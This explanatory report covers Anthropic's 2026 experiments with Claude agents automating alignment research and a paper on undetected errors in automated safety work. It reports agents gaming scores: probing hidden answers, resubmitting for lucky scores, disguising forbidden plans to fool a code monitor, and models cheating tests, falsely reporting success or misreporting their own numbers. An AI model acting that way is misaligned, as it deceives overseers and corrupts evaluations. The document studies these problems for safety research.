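Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own sandbox. They could post findings on a shared forum, store code for the others to download, and send predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. The sandboxes did not contain the correct answers. The agents could submit as often as they liked, since Wen and colleagues had found that limiting submissions stopped cheating only if the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

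Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training the student only on labels the teacher was confident about. Their best result was a PGR of 23 percent. The agents received code for these methods and reached 97 percent in five days. The nine agents worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

### Different starting points

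Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from. One suggestion pointed toward interpretability tools and another toward changing how much each training example counts. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, quotes a third, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out a model's existing knowledge without giving it any labels.

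A second team of nine agents started without suggestions. They soon settled on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score, though it was still almost three times the human researchers' 23 percent.

More detailed guidance did harm. In smaller trials, Wen and colleagues gave agents a fixed sequence of steps, which led them to run full experiments before checking whether an idea's premise was true. Without the sequence, the agents ran small tests first. The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Too many of these were about self-training again, and many that sounded principled didn't work.

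In Meta's benchmark study, a one-sentence instruction had made little difference, while detailed instructions had helped a lot. The results probably differ because Anthropic's agents could see from the score which ideas worked, so they mainly needed to avoid all trying the same thing. An agent that builds a benchmark, by contrast, has to decide what is worth measuring.

### What the agents found

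Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The best of these had a PGR of 93 percent and relies heavily on what the student already knows:

1. Show the student each pair of replies in both orders, and search its internal activity for a pattern that reverses when the order does. This pattern may represent which reply the student considers better. The search, called contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels.
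2. The search can't tell which end of the pattern means "better", so choose the reading that agrees with the teacher on most pairs.
3. Train the student on the teacher's labels, using the pairs on which the teacher and the pattern agree much more often than the others.
4. Make small random changes to the student, and keep adjusting it in the direction that makes its answers more confident and more consistent. If it gives reply A an 80 percent chance of being better when A comes first, it should also do so when A comes second.
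5. Repeat the process from 16 random starts and average the answers, leaving out the most extreme.

Another method, with a PGR of 78 percent, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness. It asks the untrained student for its own opinion in several different ways, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70 percent chance of being better, but the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 60 percent of the time on examples like this one. The probability that A is better is then

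(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The teacher's opinion lowers the probability of A, but A is still favored. The student trains on these probabilities. Its improved answers then give a better estimate of the teacher's error rates, and the cycle repeats.

The other three methods are mostly ways of choosing which of the teacher's labels to trust. One keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups similar texts (75 percent). Another trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then more gently on all of them (68 percent). The last gives less weight to labels that the student has trouble learning (62 percent).

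Wen and colleagues had expected several of the agents' directions to fail. They found most of the ideas simple and intuitive, though they called the 75 percent method "alien". Checking the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it, at least when the ideas worth reading have already been identified by score. The researchers expect ideas to become harder to verify if agents are rewarded only for results, and suggest training agents to make their work understandable.

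### Testing the methods elsewhere

The researchers then applied two of the top methods to math and coding. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on math and 47 percent on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other recovered 75 percent on math but made the student worse on coding. It depended on the student's untrained judgment, which is much weaker for code.

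Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system for its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the effect of the winning method vanished, and Anthropic's announcement calls the tested method the agents' most effective. But the technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as the Bayesian method, which had a PGR of 78 percent. If that is right, the trial is little evidence about the best method.

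The Bayesian method needs the untrained student to have fairly clear preferences, and on Anthropic's production data the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B. They suspect that letting it reason first would help, but they didn't try that. Anthropic reported no successful trial on a large model, but one failed trial doesn't show that the agents' ideas are useless for large models. Agents might also find different methods if they worked on large models from the start. For example, reinforcement learning ideas mostly failed on the small student but might work on a more capable one.

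### Gaming the score

The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some exploited patterns in the data. For example, one agent always chose the most common answer in math. In coding, an agent grouped solutions that came from the same AI model and worked out which groups were usually right. Others ran the code against tests to get the answer. Testing is a sensible way to check code, but it doesn't help supervise work that can't be tested.

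Agents also took advantage of the unlimited submissions. One trained many copies of the student from different random starts, kept the copy with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Agents learned some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. They did this only for the five examples they were least sure about.

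Wen and colleagues tried to patch the environment, but the agents found new tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, and recommends that people inspect an agent's methods as well as its results. If an agent never used the teacher, someone who reads its method can easily see that. Lucky random starts are harder to rule out, because ordinary research also keeps whatever scores best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had in effect made the test set part of the development data. The 97 percent is therefore probably somewhat inflated.

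The 94 percent on math is good evidence that the best method didn't owe most of its score to luck. But testing on new questions doesn't catch every kind of cheating. On math and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions from the different or harder source. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on several kinds of task at once and testing them on entirely new datasets.

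### How fair the comparison was

The agents had 800 hours, about seven times the 112 hours that two people would put in by working eight hours a day for a week. *Takes on automating alignment*, a LessWrong post from the same month, suggests that people could have beaten the agents by running as many experiments as the agents did. That may be true, but 800 hours is 20 working weeks for one person, and much of the case for automation is that agents can do this work in days at $22 an hour.

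More importantly, the two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could build on those tuned methods and invent new ones. The 23 percent therefore measures how well earlier methods worked on this problem, not what two good researchers could have invented in a week.

In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played" within the bounds of the experiment, though people had also chosen the problem and created the score. This understates the human contribution. People removed giveaways from the data, for example by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at each level of difficulty in the coding task. They also had to catch the cheating, or the scores would have meant little.

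Anthropic acknowledges that it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. *Takes on automating alignment* recommends reframing more alignment problems so that progress can be scored. A project on filtering training data, for instance, could be scored by how much misalignment falls for each example removed. This would extend the April approach, but each new score would need the same protection against cheating.

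### From a score to fuzzy tasks

Anthropic also hopes that progress on weak-to-strong supervision will help with research tasks that have no score, such as scoping a project. People, or a weaker model, would judge Claude's project plans and make many mistakes. A good weak-to-strong method would use those judgments to train a model that judges plans better than its supervisors. That model could then evaluate other agents' plans, providing something close to a score.

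The argument depends on a method that works across very different tasks, but the best one lost half its effect between math and coding. It also depends on the student already having good judgment, because the agents' methods mostly draw out what the student knows. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written three months before the study appeared, reports that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though they were the focus of its scalable oversight research for much of 2025. If Claude can't yet tell a good research plan from a bad one, a better way of drawing out its judgment won't help much.

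Even if the student knows the answer, the method may draw out something else. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and similar techniques on more realistic data. When statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning, most techniques picked up the political leaning, even with a prompt about accuracy. The researchers also mixed math solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer, and found that no technique was reliably less confident about the opinions. Adding labels from easier tasks helped only partly.

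The agents' 93 percent method begins with CCS and also uses the teacher's labels, which may keep it from settling on the wrong pattern. But with research plans, the most prominent pattern could easily be how professional a plan sounds. Human raters like professional-sounding plans too, so their labels might reinforce the mistake. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studies a related failure, in which the strong model becomes confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots, and suggests that high variance in the strong model could serve as an early warning.

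The hardest part is finding out whether the training worked, since a fuzzy task has no answer key from which to calculate a PGR. Bowkis and colleagues point out more generally that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task they can't evaluate. They propose practicing on tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't. Novices could then serve as the weak teacher, and the expert's judgments would be used as the correct answers. A high PGR on these tasks would make Anthropic's argument much stronger, but it wouldn't show whether the training works on questions where experts themselves are unreliable.

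Leike thinks automated research could succeed without solving this problem first. People can still read and understand what a roughly human-level researcher does, and agents could make up for poor taste by trying many things and repeating the most interesting results. The April experiment is decent evidence for trying many things, since the agents succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail. But the agents could use a score to see which attempts had succeeded. Repeating an experiment can confirm its result, but someone still has to judge what the result implies about a model's safety.

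## The August 2026 experiment: Claude agents repairing ten alignment failures

In the April experiment, Claude agents worked on one problem and were judged by one score. On August 28, 2026, Anthropic published a second experiment, in which teams of Claude agents tried to repair ten common failures in small open models. The project on a model that lies under pressure addressed one of the ten. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they already had public benchmarks.

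For August, they also changed the submission to a trained model and gave the agents only overall scores, so the agents couldn't work out hidden answers one prediction at a time, as some had in April.

### One run, from reading to scoring

To repair deception, the agents worked on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Such a model may correctly say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then give a different answer when a user offers it $200 to say what they want to hear.

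A run begins with a literature review. Four agents search for earlier work on different subjects, such as why the failure arises and how researchers measure it. They write a shared survey with instructions for reproducing each method. Five AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel. Their briefing defines the failure, names the benchmarks and gives the model's starting scores, but contains no test questions. Each agent repeats the same steps:

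1. It reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web again, and ranks a few possible methods.
2. It writes a short paper on its first choice, covering the reasoning, related work, training data and settings. The system freezes the paper before training, so the agent can't make up a rationale after seeing the result.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that gets training data from the agent itself or a larger model. Another monitor checks that the code matches the paper. If the agent edits the code, it needs fresh approval.
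4. The approved program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model. The data for a further, hidden benchmark sits under a user account that the agent has no permission to read.
6. The result goes to a shared forum with a copy of the code, so the other agents can build on it.

The agent then starts a new session with a memory file of what it has tried. The team stops after 48 hours or earlier if its scores level off.

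The rule against borrowing from larger models makes the task harder but more relevant to a company whose strongest model is the one that needs repair. Having Claude write answers for Gemma to copy might be the easiest way to make Gemma honest, but such a company wouldn't have a stronger model to write the answers. About three-quarters of the agents' methods trained the target model partly on its own outputs.

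The winning deception method recorded Gemma's answers without pressure and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. The agent warned in its paper that a model trained to ignore added text might also ignore ordinary formatting instructions. The method therefore included pairs of otherwise identical prompts, one containing a true statement and the other a false one. Gemma had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

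### How the scoring works

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the closed fraction. It works like PGR, except that the gap runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect one:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each benchmark. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three fractions multiplied together. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on every benchmark scores 60 percent, while one that closes 90, 89 and 1 percent scores only 20 percent, although its ordinary average is the same. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero.

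In one restricted run on sycophancy, the best method closed 41.0 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 1.5 percent on another. Its overall score was 6.0 percent, which implies about 3.5 percent on the third benchmark. An ordinary average of the three would have been about 15 percent.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the original August paper, give the best method's overall score for each failure, and the relative size of the larger model on which they later tried it:

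| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8× |
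| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes about them | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
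| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

### Tests outside the agents' benchmarks

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, which tested the same kind of failure in a different setting. The one for prompt injection, for example, used an agent working with tools. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. Some of these were closer to the original tests than others. The one for power seeking, for instance, used different games from the same collection.

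A narrow repair can also score well on a held-out benchmark. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues scored a prompt injection team on only one benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4 percent on the held-out one. But on two other benchmarks, it closed only 2.0 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

The experimenters used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so Petri was a less biased test. Petri has one model test another in simulated conversations. In these tests, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

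The improvement varied a lot between the two failures. Petri's judge scored behavior from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer. In three-turn conversations, the prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. The winning deception method had closed 82 percent of the benchmark gap but just over a quarter of the distance to a perfect audit score. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the winner. The agents' later benchmark gains may therefore have done little for the model's honesty elsewhere, though Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure.

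The chosen methods also worked on the larger models, the biggest of which had 14 billion parameters. This is useful evidence that the repairs weren't specific to one small model, but frontier models are much larger.

Two further runs used open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of unsafe behavior at once, only some of which were on the original list. The average Petri audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. In these runs, however, the agents were optimizing that score, so it was no longer an independent test.

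### What the repairs cost

The evaluator was supposed to reject methods that damaged a model's general abilities. It tested college-level knowledge, grade-school math and the ability to follow precise instructions. A method failed only if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the evaluator would reject the method. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. The math score also fell by 10.0 points for the reward hacking method. Each drop could have been chance on its own. But if rises and falls were equally likely and the runs were independent, all ten instruction-following scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. That figure is rough because some runs shared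 a model, but the decline is very probably real.

Anthropic's announcement that the agents had found fixes "without degrading capabilities" is too strong, because the check could rule out a collapse in capabilities but could easily miss moderate damage. Such damage also matters for safety, because a model that follows instructions less reliably is harder to control.

A model can also score better on safety by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so the week-long runs included a separate check for this. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method had a combined safety score of 21.61, while the best rejected one scored 48.02. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved too many refusals. In that week, the agents found much larger safety gains only by making the model less helpful.

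### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. They could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. The experimenters then implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times.

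The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. For deception, the best agent and human methods both centered on training the model toward its own honest answers. Anthropic reports that Claude's version did 20 percent better.

The announcement's more striking comparison exaggerates the difference between agents and researchers, because it compares the best of many attempts with an average idea. It reports that agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap while researchers closed 20 percent. The agents' figure averages the winners of several runs, and the researchers' figure averages six individual ideas. In the run described in the paper, the winner came from more than 150 attempts.

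The researchers also couldn't test their ideas and revise them. This was a serious handicap because a method scored zero if any benchmark failed to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Someone who saw such a result would probably have changed the method and tried again.

The agents needed that chance too. A team that tries 150 methods at an even pace over 48 hours will have tried about 20 after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is partly luck. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people could choose the benchmarks, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods.

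The main argument for that arrangement is its lower cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processors used for training, while each researcher received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would receive for eight hours.

### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when a person chooses their starting point. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement one of the human ideas faithfully, and could then improve it or switch to something else if it fell short. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

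Giving five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks didn't help either. The agents tried a wider range of methods at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

In April, different starting points had helped. They may have helped less in August because the literature already contains good methods for many of the failures. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' proposals used versions of one published technique. Agents that mostly refine known methods have less need for a person to suggest new directions. All the runs also began with a review of human research, so the experiment shows only that one more human idea added little.

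The familiar methods weren't always the best available. In two extra runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal it didn't find surprising enough. On sycophancy, the best benchmark score rose from 23 to 34 percent, but the resulting model did worse in the Petri audit. On power seeking, the benchmark score stayed at 41 percent, but the model was much safer in the audit. An agent that saw only the benchmark scores would have preferred the wrong method for sycophancy and had no reason to prefer the better one for power seeking.

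### What the agents needed

Chen and colleagues used sycophancy, the failure with the smallest improvement, to study which parts of the setup mattered. When agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 4.5 percent of the gap, even though they could create any examples they liked. Allowing one more technique, which trains the model to match the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised the result to 18.7 percent.

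Without restrictions, the agents reached 26.4 percent. They often adjusted the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, then used that copy as the teacher. At least for this failure, freedom to choose the training method mattered much more than freedom to choose the data.

Other tests removed parts of the agents' working environment. Without the shared forum, the best score after 150 methods fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Among agents with no internet access, those with a literature survey reached 29.4 percent and those without one reached 20.7 percent. Losing internet access did no detectable harm to agents that had the survey. These results are weak evidence about what a research team of agents needs, because they come from single runs and repeated runs of the same setup varied by more than these differences.

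### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

So far, a strong model had been repairing much weaker ones, but bootstrapping requires a weaker model to repair a stronger one. Chen and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and the early Opus scored 158.

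Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It had to work on the ten failures together. The evaluator rejected solutions that made any of the failures significantly worse, or that made Opus refuse more harmless requests or show more awareness of being tested.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

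This resembles a single bootstrapping step, and the result is encouraging. But the step was small because the two models were only two points apart. Sonnet 5 also optimized for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score, and Chen and colleagues report no held-out test for this part of the study. The released model's training had to prepare it for far more than that audit. A company would normally want to do further reinforcement learning after the repair, and nobody checked whether Sonnet 5's repair would survive it.

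Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison is hard to interpret because the production procedure must also address problems that the experiment didn't measure, such as political bias. The paper compares the 2,400 examples only with published training methods for open models, which used hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

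### The agents that cheated

After each run, AI monitors read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. They split each record into sections and looked for suspicious steps. Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent.

In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. One agent planned to copy a format from a sycophancy test and wrote that, with varied wording, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern."

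Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a winner. The lucky reruns are a fairly mild form of cheating, but the disguised plans are more worrying because the agents that wrote them understood the rule and thought about how to mislead the monitor that enforced it.

The 2.4 percent counts only the cheating that the monitors found. In Meta's HackBench test, even the best monitor missed about a quarter of the cheating commands. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It doesn't assume that future models will do the same. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* notes that the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic have all recently reported agents taking extraordinary measures to optimize an objective.

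### From "reliably" to "well-characterized"

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper, which was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* in August. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning ones researchers already know how to describe and measure.

Other changes narrow the claims further. The August paper described the methods as preserving general capability, which the later version changes to "largely preserving." The August appendix had already reported the drop in instruction-following, and Chen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog had included "largely." The revised abstract also calls the human methods "one-shot," which makes it clearer that the researchers couldn't improve them.

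The most important correction is to the explanation of why this research is comparatively safe to automate. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research in which flawed human judgment lets errors pass unnoticed. The August paper said that here "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The new version refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. This is more accurate because AI judges graded some of the tests, and fallible people still decided what counted as success by choosing all the tests before the agents started work.

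The revision also relabeled some benchmarks and dropped a reference to Anthropic's report on Claude models breaking into real systems during security tests. The main results stayed the same.

### Three ways the approach could fail

Chen and colleagues warn first about failures that are unknown or very rare. Agents have no score to improve for these failures, and a problem too minor to measure in today's models could be dangerous in a later one. They propose training a model to predict new failures from those in earlier generations, and building a tool to turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. The predictive model would have few generations to learn from, though, and the next failure might not resemble earlier ones.

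Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment research will slow down as the remaining problems get harder. In this experiment, each attempt took about 30 minutes of training, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents working in parallel would need about three months to make 150 attempts. Capabilities research could meanwhile keep getting quick feedback. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents work on the most promising ones.

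Finally, the automated researcher may become better at reward hacking. The agents in this study weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs. Chen and colleagues suggest having agents develop stronger monitoring methods and training them to make their reasoning more revealing. That training would need care, because an agent rewarded for appearing open could learn to leave out whatever would get it caught. Something similar happened when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, and the model learned to mention its shortcuts less often.

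## The UK AI Security Institute's warning about undetected errors

Anthropic chose the ten failures in its August experiment partly because benchmarks could measure them, and contrasted them with work that people find hard to supervise, such as research on scalable oversight. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., May 2026) argues that handing this harder work to AI could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the AI doing the research is scheming.

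### Failure without a schemer

In the bootstrapping plan they examine, Agent N helps estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming, and Agent N+1 later does the same for Agent N+2. These estimates have to be calibrated. If developers put the risk at 1 percent for each of many models, about one in a hundred of those models should turn out to be scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues consider the case in which the research looks convincing but contains mistakes that nobody has noticed. They set aside two other cases in which the plan fails. In one, the first agent is scheming and sabotages the research. In the other, nobody finds a way to align the next model, but people at least know that they should stop.

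Suppose the agents ask the next model 10,000 questions to which researchers already know the answers, and it answers them all truthfully. The agents conclude that the model is honest, and the reviewers agree because the experiment was large and careful. But the model may be honest only when a lie would be easy to catch. In that case, the developer would deploy a model that lies about its own research, even though the data were correct and no agent sabotaged anything.

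### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though they couldn't write down the rule they used.

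The argument concerns hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they tend to make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing reliably, so developers could train models on that feedback, but that developers have no equally reliable feedback on whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe. This is their reply to people who sometimes cite AI's progress in writing as a sign that it will learn fuzzy tasks in general.

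Capabilities research has fewer of these tasks, because developers can train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will do serious harm, but they can't safely deploy it to find out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off in which more direct feedback is often less safe to collect. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the model to be deployed.

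### Which tasks to automate first

Bowkis and colleagues don't rank the tasks in alignment research, but their definitions suggest a rough order, starting with the tasks that are easiest to check:

| Task | What people can check | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coding | Whether the code runs and reproduces known results | Whether it carries out the intended experiment |
| 2. Running evaluations | Whether a rerun gives the same scores | Whether the agent handled failed runs sensibly |
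| 3. Red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | Whether a reported failure happens again | Whether finding no failures means there are none |
| 4. Interpretability | Whether changing an internal signal changes behavior as predicted | What the signal means, and whether it means the same in a new model |
| 5. Designing measures | Whether a measure detects planted flaws | Whether it would detect flaws that arise naturally |
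| 6. Theory | Whether a proof is valid | Whether its assumptions fit real AI systems |
| 7. Combining evidence | Whether the arithmetic is right | Which results share a weakness, and how much they show together |

Theory ranks low because a theory about AI much smarter than people may rest on assumptions that nobody can test yet, whereas researchers can at least try a new measure on models with planted flaws. Developers could still automate the proofs early, since computers can check them, while people choose the definitions and assumptions.

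The tasks near the top also involve judgment. An agent doing red teaming decides which behaviors to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret the transcript and what to report. When people later judge how much the evidence shows, they may treat the agent's report as fact.

Designing measures is an especially risky task to hand to AI systems because a flawed measure misleads every later project that tries to improve the score, whereas a mistake in one experiment affects only that result. In Anthropic's April experiment, people had invented the score the agents worked toward, and other researchers had examined it for more than two years. If agents invent the score as well, a mistake in it may be harder to find.

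### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 kinds of mistake, and reviewers can recognize 90 of them. Perfect training on the reviewers' feedback would remove those 90 and make the agent's work much better. But the reviewers would catch none of the other 10 kinds, so a review that found no mistakes would be very weak evidence that there were none.

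AI may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which the model being tested can see. Models can also sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the model being tested could recognize a test by its style.

Agents produce research quickly, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly. A second agent can help review the work, but it may have the same blind spots as the first if they share training. Eventually, the argument that a superhuman model is safe may use concepts that people can't follow, leaving reviewers with no way to find an error in it.

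Some of today's errors are obvious. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Researchers could recognize these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible.

A case from November came closer to fooling the reviewer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes quick, tentative tests of Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. An automatic grader flagged some of the solutions, but the model's explanations made the flags look like bugs in the grader. Reading the code was enough to show that the flags were right and that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. But a reviewer with a thousand such reports might well have accepted the explanations.

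### Ten papers and one assumption

Evidence can mislead even if every paper is correct. To use illustrative numbers, suppose researchers initially think Agent N+1 is as likely to be scheming as not. Agent N then writes ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the new model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is safe. After ten papers, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1 percent.

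Now suppose all ten papers rest on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to play. After reading the papers, researchers still consider the assumption only 80 percent likely. If it is false, the papers say nothing about scheming, and the probability goes back to 50 percent. The overall probability is then

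0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

The risk is about 10 percent, a hundred times as high as it seemed. Ten more papers with the same assumption would barely reduce it, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. A single study that raised confidence in the assumption to 95 percent would reduce the risk to about 2.6 percent. An agent rewarded for the number of supporting results would have little reason to do that study.

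Banks made a similar mistake before 2008. They priced bundles of mortgages using data from years when house prices had mostly risen, and underestimated how many borrowers would default together when prices fell.

Researchers can easily see that two papers use the same interpretability technique, but they may miss other connections, some of which don't show up when papers are compared two at a time. Connections can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 is the first model able to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed models can't do this becomes unreliable at once.

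Safety engineers sometimes draw Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which claims depend on which others and how strongly. These help with the connections that people know about. Using fewer papers would also simplify the problem, but if an agent chose the papers, people would have to trust its choice.

Small risks also add up over generations. If each generation has an independent 2 percent chance of an unnoticed failure, the chance of at least one failure over ten generations is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98^10). One failure may be enough to compromise later generations, because the misaligned agent would help assess its successors. If a single blind spot caused most of the failures, they would tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one would be lower. But Bowkis and colleagues expect assessments to get harder as models improve, so the risk per generation may rise above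 2 percent.

### Training on easier tasks

In ordinary science, later work eventually exposes many mistakes. A mistaken safety assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone finds the error, so AI agents would have to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well from the start. One option is to train them on related tasks with reliable answers and hope the skill carries over.

Suppose people want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They can't reliably grade such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. To predict well, the agent may have to learn what makes models honest. But it may learn only how models behave in those tests. If the tests miss some kind of dishonesty, the training gives the agent no reason to look for it.

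People would also struggle to tell which of these had happened, because they couldn't grade the original task. A good theory of how models generalize could predict the outcome, but Pachocki acknowledges that nobody has one.

Researchers can at least compare training methods by testing agents on research problems whose solutions were published after the agents' training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting with older models, because more research has been published since their training data ended. These tests could show which methods transfer poorly. They would not show whether a method that did well also works on questions about models more capable than any in the experiment.

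### Breaking the judgment into pieces

The other remedy is scalable oversight, through methods such as debate and amplification that break a hard question into smaller ones.

Some of the smaller questions would still be fuzzy. For example, a judge might have to decide how much evidence an experiment on a model with a planted flaw provides about whether Agent N+1 is scheming. Experts could disagree, but most existing methods assume that one person can answer each small question correctly. Breaking up the problem is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

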